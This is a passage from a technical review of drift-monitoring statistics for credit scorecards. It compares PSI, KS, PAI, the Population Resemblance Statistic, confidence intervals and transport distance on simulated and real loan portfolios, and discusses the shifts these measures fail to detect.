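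| Accounts in both samples | False alarms, two-sample threshold | False alarms, one-sample threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 80% | almost zero | almost zero |

The one-sample threshold gives too many false alarms when the samples share few accounts. When they share many, both thresholds are far too high, and the lender will miss shifts it could have detected. In practice some shared accounts will have moved between bins, so the true rates lie between the row for the actual overlap and the first row.

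It is simpler to avoid the overlap by comparing the reference sample only with accounts opened since the reference date. The two groups are then separate, so the two-sample threshold is valid again. For the shared accounts, the lender can count how many moved to a higher bin and how many to a lower one. If there is no general trend, the two counts should be about equal, and the lender can use a coin-toss calculation to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For example, if 1,000 accounts changed bins and 560 of them moved down, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.02%.

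## Thresholds set from the size of shift a lender can tolerate

The tests in the previous section check whether a lender's population has changed, and a large lender's nearly always has. In the example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a rise of half a percentage point in the share of men among 100,000 customers produced a KS p-value of 0.15%.

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the change. If the share of men among customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, the p-value is about 78% with 1,000 customers and 32% with 10,000. With only 50 customers, a rise from 25 men to 30 is a change of ten percentage points, but its p-value is 20%, so a lender that investigated only changes with p-values below 5% would ignore it.

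The PSI test has the same problem, as du Pisanie and Visagie's example of a half-point move between two score bands showed. To avoid such alerts, a lender has to decide how large a change needs no action (the tolerated shift), then check whether the real change is larger.

### Other measures of the size of a shift

Du Pisanie and Visagie proposed measuring the largest relative change in any bin's share, where relative change is the change in share divided by the reference share. In their example the tolerated shift is 20%, so a bin that held 10% of customers may hold between 8% and 12%. They advise a lower limit where the lender has a large exposure and the product is very sensitive to price. A lender could also set stricter limits for riskier bins.

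Du Pisanie and colleagues add two measures of their own:

- The effect size divides the change in a bin's share by √(r × (1 − r)), where r is the reference share, and then averages the results over all bins, weighting each by r.
- The overlap adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. An overlap of 80% means that 80% of one population matches people in the same bins of the other.

The next table applies these measures to five changes.

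| Change | PSI | Largest relative change | Effect size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men rise from 50% to 50.5% | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.010 | 99.5% |
| The ten-bin portfolio of 2,000 borrowers | 0.025 | 30% | 0.047 | 92.9% |
| One band of ten falls from 10% to 5%, another rises to 15% | 0.055 | 50% | 0.033 | 95% |
| A group grows from 1% to 5%, and ten equal bins shrink to make room | 0.066 | 400% | 0.017 | 96% |
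| Five bands of ten fall to 5%, five rise to 15% | 0.275 | 50% | 0.167 | 75% |

The measures differ most on the small group that grows fivefold. It is by far the most serious of the five by largest relative change, but ranks below the ten-bin portfolio by effect size and overlap. If the model's training data included few borrowers like these, the lender should probably worry about the growth.

The largest relative change is also the measure most sensitive to small bins. With 10,000 people in each sample and no shift, a bin that holds 1% of the population will show a change of 20% or more about 16% of the time. For a bin that holds 3%, the chance is about 1.3%, and for one that holds 10%, it is almost zero. In simulations by Du Pisanie and colleagues, the distribution of income had not changed and its PSI was 0.002, but one small bin grew from about 3% to 3.7% of customers. That made the largest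 relative change 24%, above the 20% limit.

Du Pisanie and Visagie allow for sampling error by raising the threshold for smaller samples. They simulate a population that has shifted as far as the lender tolerates, with bands alternating between 8% and 12% of customers. For a product offered to the best six of ten bands, the threshold is 43.0% with 1,000 customers, 27.2% with 10,000 and 20.7% with a million. Their threshold for 20 bands and 1,000 customers is lower, at 40.0%, which can't be right because smaller bands vary more. It should be above 55%.

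The effect size has no settled threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend 0.1, but when they simulated a five-point move in each of six characteristics, that threshold would have missed four of the moves, so they used 0.05 instead. The overlap was more consistent, staying between 93% and 96% for all six characteristics while the PSI ranged from 0.008 to 0.024. It is also the easiest of these measures to explain to managers. But sampling variation lowers the overlap even when nothing has shifted. With ten equal bins, it averages about 98% for two samples of 10,000 and 83% for two samples of 100.

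Taplin and Hunt's Population Accuracy Index (PAI), from 2019, measures how uncertain a model's predictions are for current borrowers compared with the reference sample. For a linear model with one numeric characteristic, du Pisanie and colleagues give the formula as

PAI = ½ × (1 + S ÷ R)

where R is the average squared distance of the reference values from their mean, and S is the average squared distance of the current values from that same mean. A PAI below 1.1 means no substantial change, and 1.5 or more means a substantial one.

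Du Pisanie and colleagues show a weakness of the PAI with a toy example. The reference values are −2, 1 and 1, and the current values are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. No current value lies in the reference range, but the PAI is 0.86, which counts as no change. This result is by design, because a fitted line's predictions are most certain near the mean of its data, and the current values are on average closer to that mean than the reference values are. But this certainty depends on the straight-line relationship also holding for the current values.

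The PAI also reacts slowly when the whole population moves. If a normally distributed score shifts by d standard deviations, the PSI calculated without bins is d² and the PAI is 1 + d²/2. The PAI reaches 1.5 only after a shift of one full standard deviation, when the PSI is 1.0. That shift is 60 points on the earlier score scale, or an eightfold change in the odds of repaying. For a characteristic with equal-sized categories, the PAI is always 1, because the model estimates each category with equal precision.

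The PAI is better suited than the PSI to detecting borrowers unlike those the model was built on. If the spread of a characteristic grows by half, the PAI is 1.63, and if it shrinks by a third, the PAI is 0.72. The PSI without bins is 0.35 in both cases, although only the wider spread brings in such borrowers. However, scorecards use logistic regression, for which the PAI has no simple formula, so the lender has to estimate it by simulation.

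### The Population Resemblance Statistic

Potgieter and colleagues build the tolerated shift into the test itself. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is the chi-square divergence under another name, so it is 0.0256 for the ten-bin portfolio. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance δ, the largest change in any bin's share that needs no action, in percentage points.
2. Set up two hypotheses. The stricter one is that no bin has moved by more than δ, and the looser one is that no bin has moved by more than a multiple of δ, such as 2δ. They are nested, because any population that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the looser one.
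3. Find the worst case under each hypothesis. With an even number of bins, half of them gain the full amount and half lose it. With ten equal bins and a δ of one percentage point, the true PRS is then 0.01 for δ and 0.04 for 2δ.
4. Set the red line so that a population in the worst case for δ lands above it only 5% of the time.
5. Set the amber line so that a population in the worst case for 2δ lands below it only 10% of the time.

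The lender keeps using the model below the amber line, monitors it more closely between the amber and red lines, and rebuilds it above the red line. Both lines come from the non-central chi-square distribution.

This design lets a lender set the risk of overreacting to a harmless shift separately from the risk of missing a large one. The results depend on the tolerance δ, which Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting at 0.7 times the smallest standard error of any bin's share. Standard errors shrink as samples grow, so the recommended tolerance shrinks too. The table also gives the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which follows from the chi-square distribution.

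| Borrowers and bins | Recommended δ, in percentage points | Amber line | Red line | Amber or red with no shift | Red with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 5 bins | 3.96 | 0.074 | 0.257 | 45% | 1.2% |
| 500 in 10 bins | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 in 10 bins | 0.47 | 0.0077 | 0.0122 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 in 20 bins | 0.15 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For a given number of bins, the thresholds are inversely proportional to the sample size, and the false-alarm rates do not depend on it. With the recommended δ, the PRS is therefore an ordinary chi-square test of no change, with unusual significance levels. Potgieter and colleagues criticise such tests for flagging negligible shifts in large samples, but their own version does the same. With 100,000 borrowers and ten bins, the red threshold is 0.00024. If one band fell from 10% to 9.5% of borrowers and another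 rose from 10% to 10.5%, the PRS would be 0.0005, above the red threshold, and the lender would have to rebuild its model.

The recommended settings also produce many false alarms in small portfolios. With 50 borrowers in five bins, they flag an unchanged population as amber or red about 45% of the time, compared with about 29% under the fixed PSI cut-off of 0.10.

A lender could keep the tolerance from shrinking by fixing δ itself, but then the green and red zones overlap in large samples. With ten bins and a δ of one percentage point, the amber line rises above the red line at about 1,000 borrowers. With 10,000 borrowers, the amber line is about 0.036 and the red line 0.014, so a PRS of 0.02 would be both green and red.

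### Results on South African portfolios

Potgieter and colleagues applied the PRS to the 20 real portfolios whose bin counts they publish, and compared it with the fixed PSI cut-offs, a PSI test using the two-sample chi-square thresholds, and the KS test. For both tests, a p-value below 1% is red and one from 1% to 10% is amber. Each cell shows the number of green, amber and red results.

| Portfolios | Fixed PSI cut-offs | PSI test | PRS | KS test |
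|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with 50 borrowers | 1 / 3 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 1 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| 4 with 500 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| 4 with 2,000 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| 6 with 10,000 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 6 |

The table shows only how often each method raises an alert. It can't support Potgieter and colleagues' conclusion that the PRS is "universally competent" across sample sizes, because nobody knows which portfolios had changed enough to harm the model, and the comparison includes no default data.

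One of the red results seems too severe. Under the PRS, the portfolio needs a new model, although it has 10,000 borrowers and a PSI of only 0.0045, every bin is within 0.72 percentage points of its expected 5%, and the overlap is 97.2%. If the reference were also a sample of 10,000, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. With a looser set of parameters that Potgieter and colleagues also tried, this portfolio becomes amber, two amber portfolios become green, and the other 17 results stay the same.

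The KS column probably overstates how much these portfolios changed. The published p-values are consistent with putting the bin counts in sorted order, which gives the highest possible KS statistic. The ten-bin portfolio of 2,000 borrowers is red in that order but would be green in the mixed order shown earlier.

### Comparing an interval with the tolerance

A simpler method is to calculate a confidence interval for the true PSI and compare it with the tolerance. Equivalence testing, which researchers use to show that two drugs have similar effects, takes this approach. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the rule for comparing models. The researcher fixes the margin before the experiment and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. A 90% interval limits the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence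 to 5%.

The PRS starts from the assumption that the shift is tolerable and looks for evidence against it, whereas an equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) shows that the two kinds of test can detect differences of about the same size, up to a constant factor. The choice between them is mostly about what a lender should conclude from weak data. An interval makes that visible, because it has three possible outcomes:

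- If the whole interval is below the tolerance, the lender needs to take no action.
- If the whole interval is above it, the lender should investigate.
- If the interval includes the tolerance, the data can't settle the matter.

For small shifts, if the reference distribution is known exactly, the standard error of the PSI is about 2 × √(PSI ÷ m), where m is the number of current borrowers. If the reference is also a sample, of n people, the standard error is about 2 × √(PSI × (1/n + 1/m)).

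For the ten-bin portfolio, the standard error is 2 × √(0.025 ÷ 2,000), or 0.0071. The 95% interval is 0.025 ± 0.014, or about 0.011 to 0.039. Ba's full formula, which includes the covariance between the two KL directions, gives the same result. Omitting the covariance would roughly halve the variance. The chi-square test in the previous section showed that this shift is real, and the interval shows that its PSI is well below 0.10.

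The interval is slightly too high, because chance adds about 0.0045 to the PSI here. An interval from the non-central chi-square distribution, which allows for this, runs from about 0.010 to 0.036. Neither interval should replace the chi-square test for deciding whether there is any shift.

The 90% interval for the same portfolio is 0.013 to 0.037. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 can leave the model alone, one with a tolerance of 0.01 should investigate, and one with a tolerance of 0.02 can't yet tell whether the shift is too large. The choice of tolerance matters more than the choice of statistic. Ba suggests a scale for divergences, from negligible below 0.01 to large above 0.20, but does not derive it. The scale is therefore as arbitrary as the 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds.

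A lender can set the tolerance δ from the change in average PD it is willing to accept. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no bin's share changes by more than δ, the average PD changes by at most δ times the sum of the bins' PDs. With the fictional PDs from the ten-bin table, a δ of two percentage points limits the change to 1.15 points, or to 0.83 points when gains in some bins must equal losses in others. With ten equal bins, the largest PSI that this δ allows is about 0.04.

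With a PSI tolerance of 0.05, 90% intervals give the following results for the 14 South African portfolios with at least 500 borrowers:

| Method | No action | Uncertain, or closer monitoring | Investigate or rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, tolerance of 0.05 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| PRS | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Fixed PSI cut-offs | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The portfolio of 10,000 borrowers with a PSI of 0.0045 has an interval of about 0.002 to 0.007, so it needs no action. The intervals are of little use for the portfolios of 50 borrowers. The one with the lowest PSI, 0.072, has an interval from below zero to about 0.20.

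### How many borrowers a lender needs

A lender can also use the non-central chi-square distribution to calculate in advance how large a sample it needs. The table gives the sample size for an 80% chance of success at each of three tasks, assuming ten bins, an exact reference and a 5% error rate.

| Tolerated PSI | Detect a shift of exactly this size | Show that an unchanged population is within the tolerance | Show that a shift of half this size is within the tolerance |
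|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 780 | 830 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 310 | 330 | 1,560 |
| 0.10 | 160 | 170 | 780 |

Detecting a shift takes much less data than showing that a moderate one is tolerable. A lender with 500 current borrowers and a PSI tolerance of 0.05 has more than enough data to detect a shift of that size, but too little to show that a portfolio with a true PSI of 0.025 is within tolerance.

If the reference is a sample of the same size as the current one, all these numbers double. If it is a different size, it limits what the lender can show. With a reference of 2,000 people and a tolerance of 0.05, the lender would need about 7,000 current borrowers to clear a shift of half the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, no number of current borrowers would be enough, because the reference would need more than 3,900 people. Ba makes the same point about detecting drift, that no amount of current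 data can make up for a reference that is too small.

Ba's planning formula overestimates the data needed to detect drift. In an example with five categories and 5,000 reference records, it requires about 2,400 current records for a 90% chance of detecting a KL divergence of 0.015, while the chi-square test needs only about 570. The formula requires more because the estimate must be 1.96 standard errors above zero. Ba's simulated detection rates are also too low. With a KL divergence of 0.02 and 1,000 records in each sample, Ba reports that the likelihood-ratio test, which is nearly equivalent to the PSI test, detects drift 69% of the time, but Ba's own formula implies about 96%.

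For a small lender, the waiting time may matter more than the formula. A lender with 50 new loans a month, a PSI tolerance of 0.05 and an exact reference would need about seven months to show that an unchanged population is within tolerance. If the true PSI were 0.025, the lender would need more than two and a half years, and the population would probably have changed again by then.

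## Changes the statistics do not detect

A larger sample of borrowers makes a drift check more sensitive, but only to changes in the shares it compares. Earlier sections covered two ways of missing a change: movement inside a bin, and a reference sample that moves forward as the population drifts. The failures below come mostly from what the statistics measure, so better settings help with only some of them.

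### Default rates that rise in every score band

A risk shift leaves all three statistics at zero, as the first section showed, even when the shift is large. If a recession doubles the default rate in each of the ten score bands from the earlier table, defaults rise from 575 to 1,150 in every 10,000 borrowers, but the model's average PD is still 5.75%. The separation KS does use outcomes, but it rises from 42 to 45, which looks like an improvement.

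Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, simulated a change in loan outcomes with no change in borrowers' characteristics, using 1.37 million loans from the US lender Lending Club. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008, then reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans in each later year. About 16% of the 2013 loans had defaulted, and reversing a quarter of the outcomes would raise that to about 33% if the loans were picked at random. In all ten years, the PSI of the score, the PSI of the characteristics and two measures of the model's confidence were exactly the same with and without the reversals.

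This result was inevitable because none of those measures uses the outcomes. Solozobov treats it as a check on the program, not a discovery about loans.

Disagreement between fixed models also depends only on the characteristics, so it can't react to a pure risk shift, although Solozobov suggests watching for it as a sign of this kind of change. Disagreement could help if the lender had trained one of the models on more recent defaults, because those outcomes would provide new information.

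*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls a stable score distribution necessary but not sufficient for a reliable model. It is right that stability is not sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong, because a model can stay accurate when the population shifts, as in the example with groups A and B in the first section.

### How far borrowers have moved

The PSI and the KS statistic do not show how far borrowers have moved between bins, as the section on calculating them explained. The transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, does. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the share of people who move multiplied by how far they go. *Estimating Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2019) describes it as the area between two cumulative curves, where the KS statistic is the greatest height between them.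 For binned data, it adds up the gaps between the running totals, as Tom's measure does:

W = Σ |C − R| × d

where C and R are the running totals at the boundary between two neighbouring bins, d is the distance between those bins, and the sum covers all the boundaries. A lender can set d to 1 and measure the distance in bins, or use the difference between the two bins' PDs. If 5% of borrowers move from bin 10 to bin 1, the running totals differ by 0.05 at all nine boundaries. The PD differences add up to 19.5 percentage points, so W is 0.05 × 19.5, or 0.975 points.

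| Change | PSI | KS | W in bins | W in PD points | Average PD (5.75% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of borrowers move from bin 6 to bin 5 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.80% |
| 5% move from bin 2 to bin 1 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 6.15% |
| 5% move from bin 10 to bin 1 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.975 | 6.73% |
| Odd-numbered bins fall to 5%, even-numbered bins rise to 15% | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 5.13% |
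| The portfolio of 2,000 in the mixed order shown earlier | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 5.71% |

Measuring W in PD points rather than bins is better for a lender, because moves from bin 6 to 5 and from bin 2 to 1 are both one bin long, but one adds eight times as many expected defaults as the other. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) proves that W is never smaller than the difference between the two averages, so in PD points it is an upper limit on how far a change in the mix of borrowers has moved the average PD. W equals the change in average PD if every borrower moves in the same direction, and exceeds it if some moves cancel out, as in the last row.

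The transport distance W barely responds when people move back and forth between neighbouring bins, so the fourth row has five times the PSI of the third but a smaller W. W also has no accepted cut-off, though a permutation test can supply one. With 2,000 people in each sample and no shift, W averages about 0.19 points by chance under these PDs, so the last row's 0.22 is unremarkable. W has no sign, so the lender still needs the average PD to see whether risk has risen or fallen.

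### Risk factors that start to fall on the same people

Suppose a scorecard has two warning flags, a missed payment in the past year and a credit card close to its limit. Each applies to 20% of borrowers and multiplies the odds of default by four. In the reference sample the flags are independent, so only 4% of borrowers have both. Later they nearly always occur together.

| Flags | PD from the model | Reference share | Current share |
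|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | 64% | 78% |
| One | 7.5% | 32% | 4% |
| Both | 24.6% | 4% | 18% |

Each flag still applies to 20% of borrowers, so the PSI of each characteristic is zero. The average score is also unchanged, because the total number of points deducted for flags is the same. But the average PD rises from 4.7% to 6.3%, because a second flag adds more to a borrower's PD than the first. Sorting borrowers into three score bands by number of flags gives a PSI of 0.82.

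Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) give an example in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*. Each of three inputs takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both samples, so testing the inputs separately would detect no change. But the values occur in different combinations, and the model's outputs change from 3, 8 and 15 to 9, 8 and 6. They therefore recommend checking the predictions, but add that this can also miss changes in the inputs.

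The Population Accuracy Index (PAI) can cover several characteristics at once, and du Pisanie and colleagues note that it has an exact formula for linear models with more than one input. It would not detect the change in the two flags, though. Because the flags were unrelated in the reference sample, the PAI depends only on how each one varies by itself, and stays at exactly 1. If the flags had instead gone from overlapping to unrelated, the PAI would be about 3.2, far above its cut-off of 1.5.

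A check on the score can also miss drift. Suppose three flags each lower the score by the same number of points. In the reference sample, 10% of borrowers have flags A and B and another 10% have only C. In the current sample, 10% have A and C and another 10% have only B. Each flag still applies to 10% of borrowers, and every score band still holds the same share of borrowers. If borrowers with both A and C default more often than the scorecard assumes, defaults will rise without being detected by checks on the individual flags or on the score.

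To detect a change in the relationship between characteristics, a lender has to compare pairs of them. Du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie (2022), in *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards*, say that scorecards with five to fifteen characteristics are common, which makes between 10 and 105 pairs. Each pair also has many more bins than a single characteristic, so false alarms and empty bins are a bigger problem. It is probably best to check only the few pairs the lender has reason to worry about.

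### Many small moves, and moves that cancel out

In their 2023 review, du Pisanie and colleagues simulated two populations of 10,000 customers with a ten-characteristic scorecard. In one test, they moved five percentage points of customers from one category to another in each of six characteristics. Four of the moves raised risk and two lowered it. The table adds an estimate of each move's effect on the average PD, calculated from the relative default rates they assume and an overall rate of 10%. For example, new customers default at about 20.1% and existing ones at 7.5%, so moving five percentage points of customers from existing to new raises the average PD by about 0.63 points.

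| Characteristic | Move | PSI in the simulation | Estimated effect on the average PD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women to men | 0.0079 | +0.56 |
| Existing customer | Existing to new | 0.0160 | +0.63 |
| Credit enquiries | None to one | 0.0175 | +0.10 |
| Cards with other providers | None to one | 0.0105 | +0.08 |
| Province | Gauteng to Western Cape | 0.0102 | −0.12 |
| Application method | Branch to online | 0.0244 | −0.32 |

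The estimates add up to 0.93 percentage points. In the simulation, the average PD rose by 0.75 points, from 9.92% to 10.67%, which is about 75 more expected defaults among 10,000 customers. Part of the 0.18-point difference is probably chance, since the rate also moved by 0.16 points in a test where nothing had changed.

All six characteristics have a PSI well below 0.10. The PSI is a poor guide to which of them matters. Gender has the smallest PSI but the second-largest effect on risk, while the characteristic with the largest PSI lowers risk.

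The PSI of the ten PD groups is 0.0055, smaller than that of any characteristic that moved. It is this small because the PSI grows with the square of a shift. For normally distributed scores, 0.0055 corresponds to a shift of 0.07 standard deviations. That is between four and five points on the earlier score scale, which raises a typical applicant's odds of default by about a sixth.

A statistical test would have detected this shift. With 10,000 people in each sample and ten bins, the 5% threshold for PSI is 0.0034, and chance would produce a PSI of 0.0055 or more only about 0.1% of the time. The lender misses the shift when it only asks whether the shift is large. The 90% confidence interval is 0.002 to 0.009, so even a lender with a strict PSI tolerance of 0.01 would take no action.

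In the other test, two larger moves had opposite effects on the average PD. The share of customers with no recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40%, while the share with two fell from 20% to 10%. The share with no card from another provider fell from 50% to 30%, and the share with one rose from 30% to 50%. By the same method as before, the change in enquiries lowers the average PD by about 0.53 points and the change in cards raises it by 0.32. The simulated average fell from 9.92% to 9.69%.

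In the 2022 paper's third case, both changes raise risk. Existing customers fall from 80% to 57% of the population, and the share with three recent enquiries rises from 15% to 50%. The paper does not report the average PD, but its assumed default rates imply a rise from 10% to about 15%.

| Simulated change | PSI of the characteristics that moved | PSI of the ten PD groups | Average PD |
|---|---|---|---|
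| Six moves of five points | 0.008 to 0.024 | 0.0055 | 9.92% to 10.67% |
| Two moves that offset each other | 0.095 and 0.205 | 0.019 | 9.92% to 9.69% |
| Two large moves towards higher risk | 0.256 and 0.800 | 0.093 | 10% to about 15% (estimated) |

The last row is the most worrying because expected defaults rise by about half while the PSI of the PD groups stays below 0.10. A lender that checks the score first and stops there would do nothing, even though the PSI of both characteristics is above 0.25.

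The PSI of a characteristic shows which input has changed, but not whether the change matters for risk. The PSI of the PD groups shows whether the mix of risk has changed, but it is close to zero for small shifts. The average PD shows the direction and size of the change in expected defaults, but increases and decreases can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that none of the measures they reviewed shows the effect of a change on the model's overall output, and say they are developing one that does. Until that measure is available, a lender can report the average PD alongside the PSI with very little extra work.

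### A segment hidden in the total

Suppose 10% of applicants come through a broker, and the broker starts sending riskier people. Before the change, each of the ten score bands held 10% of the broker's applicants. Afterwards, each of the five riskiest bands holds 16% and each of the five safest holds 4%. Nothing changes for the other 90% of applicants.

| | Broker's applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
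| PSI | 0.416 | 0.0036 |
| KS statistic | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Average PD | 5.75% to 8.24% | 5.75% to 6.00% |

Across all applicants, each band's share changes by a tenth as much as it does among the broker's applicants. The KS statistic is therefore a tenth as large, but the PSI is less than a hundredth as large.

Opposite shifts in two segments can also cancel out. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of mortgage and credit card customers and uses one scorecard for both. The mortgage customers shift towards the riskier bands as the broker's applicants did, and the card customers shift by the same amount towards the safer ones. Each band still holds 10% of the total, so the PSI is zero and the average PD is unchanged. But these statistics give every customer equal weight, whatever the size of the loan. If the average mortgage is ten times the average card balance, the average PD weighted by loan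 size rises from 5.75% to 7.8%.

Conversely, a total can shift only because the segments have changed size. Shanbhag and colleagues advise keeping each segment in similar proportions in the two samples, to avoid the misleading totals known as Simpson's paradox. That advice suits a lender checking whether its customers have changed within each segment, but a lender checking how its whole portfolio has changed should leave the proportions as they are.

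### Small groups at the ends of the score range

The KS test uses the same threshold across the whole score range, although chance produces much smaller gaps near the ends. With two samples of 1,000 people, the gap between the running totals has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 0.4 points where the running total is 1%, and the threshold is 6.1 points in both places. The riskiest 1% of borrowers would have to grow to more than 7% of the sample to trigger the test by themselves. A separate test of that group would detect the growth at about 1.9%.

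*Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an extreme example in which five values in a sample of 20 lie at or beyond the end of the reference range, and the KS test still does not reject at the 10% level.

The KS statistic can stay small when the share of borrowers at the risky end of the score range grows. This weakness is serious for lenders because defaults are concentrated there. Suppose the riskiest 1% of borrowers have a probability of default (PD) of 40%, and everyone else averages 5.4%. If that group grows to 4% of borrowers, the average PD rises from 5.7% to 6.8%, but the KS statistic is only 0.03.

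The PSI does better only if the group has its own bin, in which case it is about 0.043, above the 5% threshold of 0.034 for ten bins and two samples of 1,000. If the lender uses ten equal bins, the group falls inside the lowest one and the PSI is 0.007.

The KS statistic also responds weakly when scores spread out but their average stays the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that KS performs well for shifts in the average and KL divergence for changes in the spread. If the standard deviation of the scores in the earlier example rises from 60 to 72 points, the PSI without bins is 0.067 and the KS statistic is 0.044. A drop of about 16 points in the average score gives the same PSI but a KS statistic of 0.103. With 1,000 people in each sample, the KS test would typically detect the drop and miss the wider spread.

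The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to gaps near the ends of the distributions, where chance produces less variation. *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) compared the tests by simulation. The KS test was the most powerful when the groups differed in the centre of the distribution. When they differed only in a tail, its detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate, even with a sample size of 4,000. The Anderson-Darling test detected the tail difference 62% of the time at that size, but was little better than chance at 1,000.

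*A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) proposes a test that combines the Anderson-Darling weights with the transport distance, so it accounts for both the tails and how far the scores have moved. For most lenders, a separate bin for the riskiest few per cent is a simpler fix.

### What the model does not record

A drift check covers only the lender's data. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a marketing scorecard, which predicts who will accept an offer. A change of sales agent can affect how many customers accept, even if the customers are the same as before. They also mention collections scorecards, which predict which borrowers in arrears will repay. Higher inflation or interest rates can reduce borrowers' ability to pay well before the scorecard's data changes.

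For example, if prices rise by 10% and incomes stay the same, every applicant stays in the same income bin, so the PSI for income is zero even though they can all afford less.

A lender could check some of the facts that its model lacks. Suppose that 10% of the borrowers in a score band work in one industry and default at a rate of 13%, while the rest default at 3%. The band's default rate is 4%, which is the PD that the model assigns. If the industry's share of the band rises to 30%, the default rate becomes 6%, but the model still predicts 4% because industry is not one of its characteristics. This is a risk shift when measured on the model's characteristics, since borrowers with the same characteristics now default more often. A lender that records each borrower's employer could also detect it as a population shift, with a PSI of 0.27 for industry within the band.

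Running the PSI on characteristics outside the model can reveal some changes that would otherwise appear only as unexplained defaults, but the extra checks also produce more false alarms. The best characteristics to add are those that the lender already collects and has some reason to link to default, such as industry, region, loan purpose and the broker or branch that brought in the customer.

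## What loan data show about drift alerts and model accuracy

A lender can tell whether a drift alert was useful only by checking the model's accuracy once borrowers have repaid or defaulted. Few studies of real loans publish both the drift statistic and the later accuracy, so the evidence is limited.

Accuracy has two parts, ranking ability and calibration. Most studies measure ranking ability by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the PDs match actual default rates.

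An alert that comes with a drop in accuracy is a hit, and a drop without an alert is a miss. An alert without a drop is a harmless alert, which differs from a false alarm because the borrowers really have changed.

### One red alert at Lending Club

In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on Lending Club's published records of 1.12 million approved loans from 2007 to 2016, and used the same loans as the reference sample for the PSI. Tiwari tuned the model on the 2017 loans and tested it on the 2018 loans.

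| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 169,300 | 56,311 |
| PSI of revolving credit use | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| PSI of the interest rate | 0.074 | 0.153 |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Default rate | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| Brier score | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Brier score if every PD equalled that year's default rate | 0.178 | 0.133 |

The usual cut-offs give no alerts for 2017. For 2018, they give a red alert for revolving credit use (the share of their card limits that borrowers are using) and an amber one for the interest rate. Both were false alarms about the model's ranking ability, since the AUC did not fall. It rose slightly, but its 95% interval for 2018 runs from 0.705 to 0.716, so the rise could easily be chance.

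The calibration results are less reassuring. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the PD and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. The score was lower in 2018, but it also falls when defaults become rarer, so a fairer test compares the model with a constant PD equal to the year's default rate. The model's score was 10% lower than this baseline's in 2017 but only 4% lower in 2018. In 2018, PDs differed from actual default rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points, which is large for a default rate of 15.8%. Judged by calibration, the 2018 alerts were correct. The 2017 figure may overstate the model's accuracy, though, because Tiwari tuned the model on that year.

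Tiwari states neither the bins nor an alert threshold, and lists PSI values for only 12 of the model's 18 characteristics. The number of alerts depends heavily on which of the rules from earlier sections a lender applies to them:

| Rule | Alerts in 2017 | Alerts in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold from sampling error, assuming ten bins | 10 | 12 |
| PSI above a tolerance of 0.05 | 2 | 4 |
| PSI of 0.10 or more | 0 | 2 |
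| PSI above 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

With samples this large, the sampling-error threshold is about 0.0001 in 2017 and 0.0003 in 2018. It flags almost every characteristic in both years, while the AUC stays the same.

The list also omits loan term and home ownership, which were among the five characteristics that most influenced the 2018 predictions. Revolving credit use, which triggered the red alert, was not among them. The interest rate was one of the five, but Lending Club sets it, so the amber alert may only reflect a change in the company's prices.

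### Loans that had not finished

The way Tiwari selected loans may explain much of the 2018 results. Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, and the published records stop at the end of 2018. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off, so a loan made in 2018 is included only if it ended within months.

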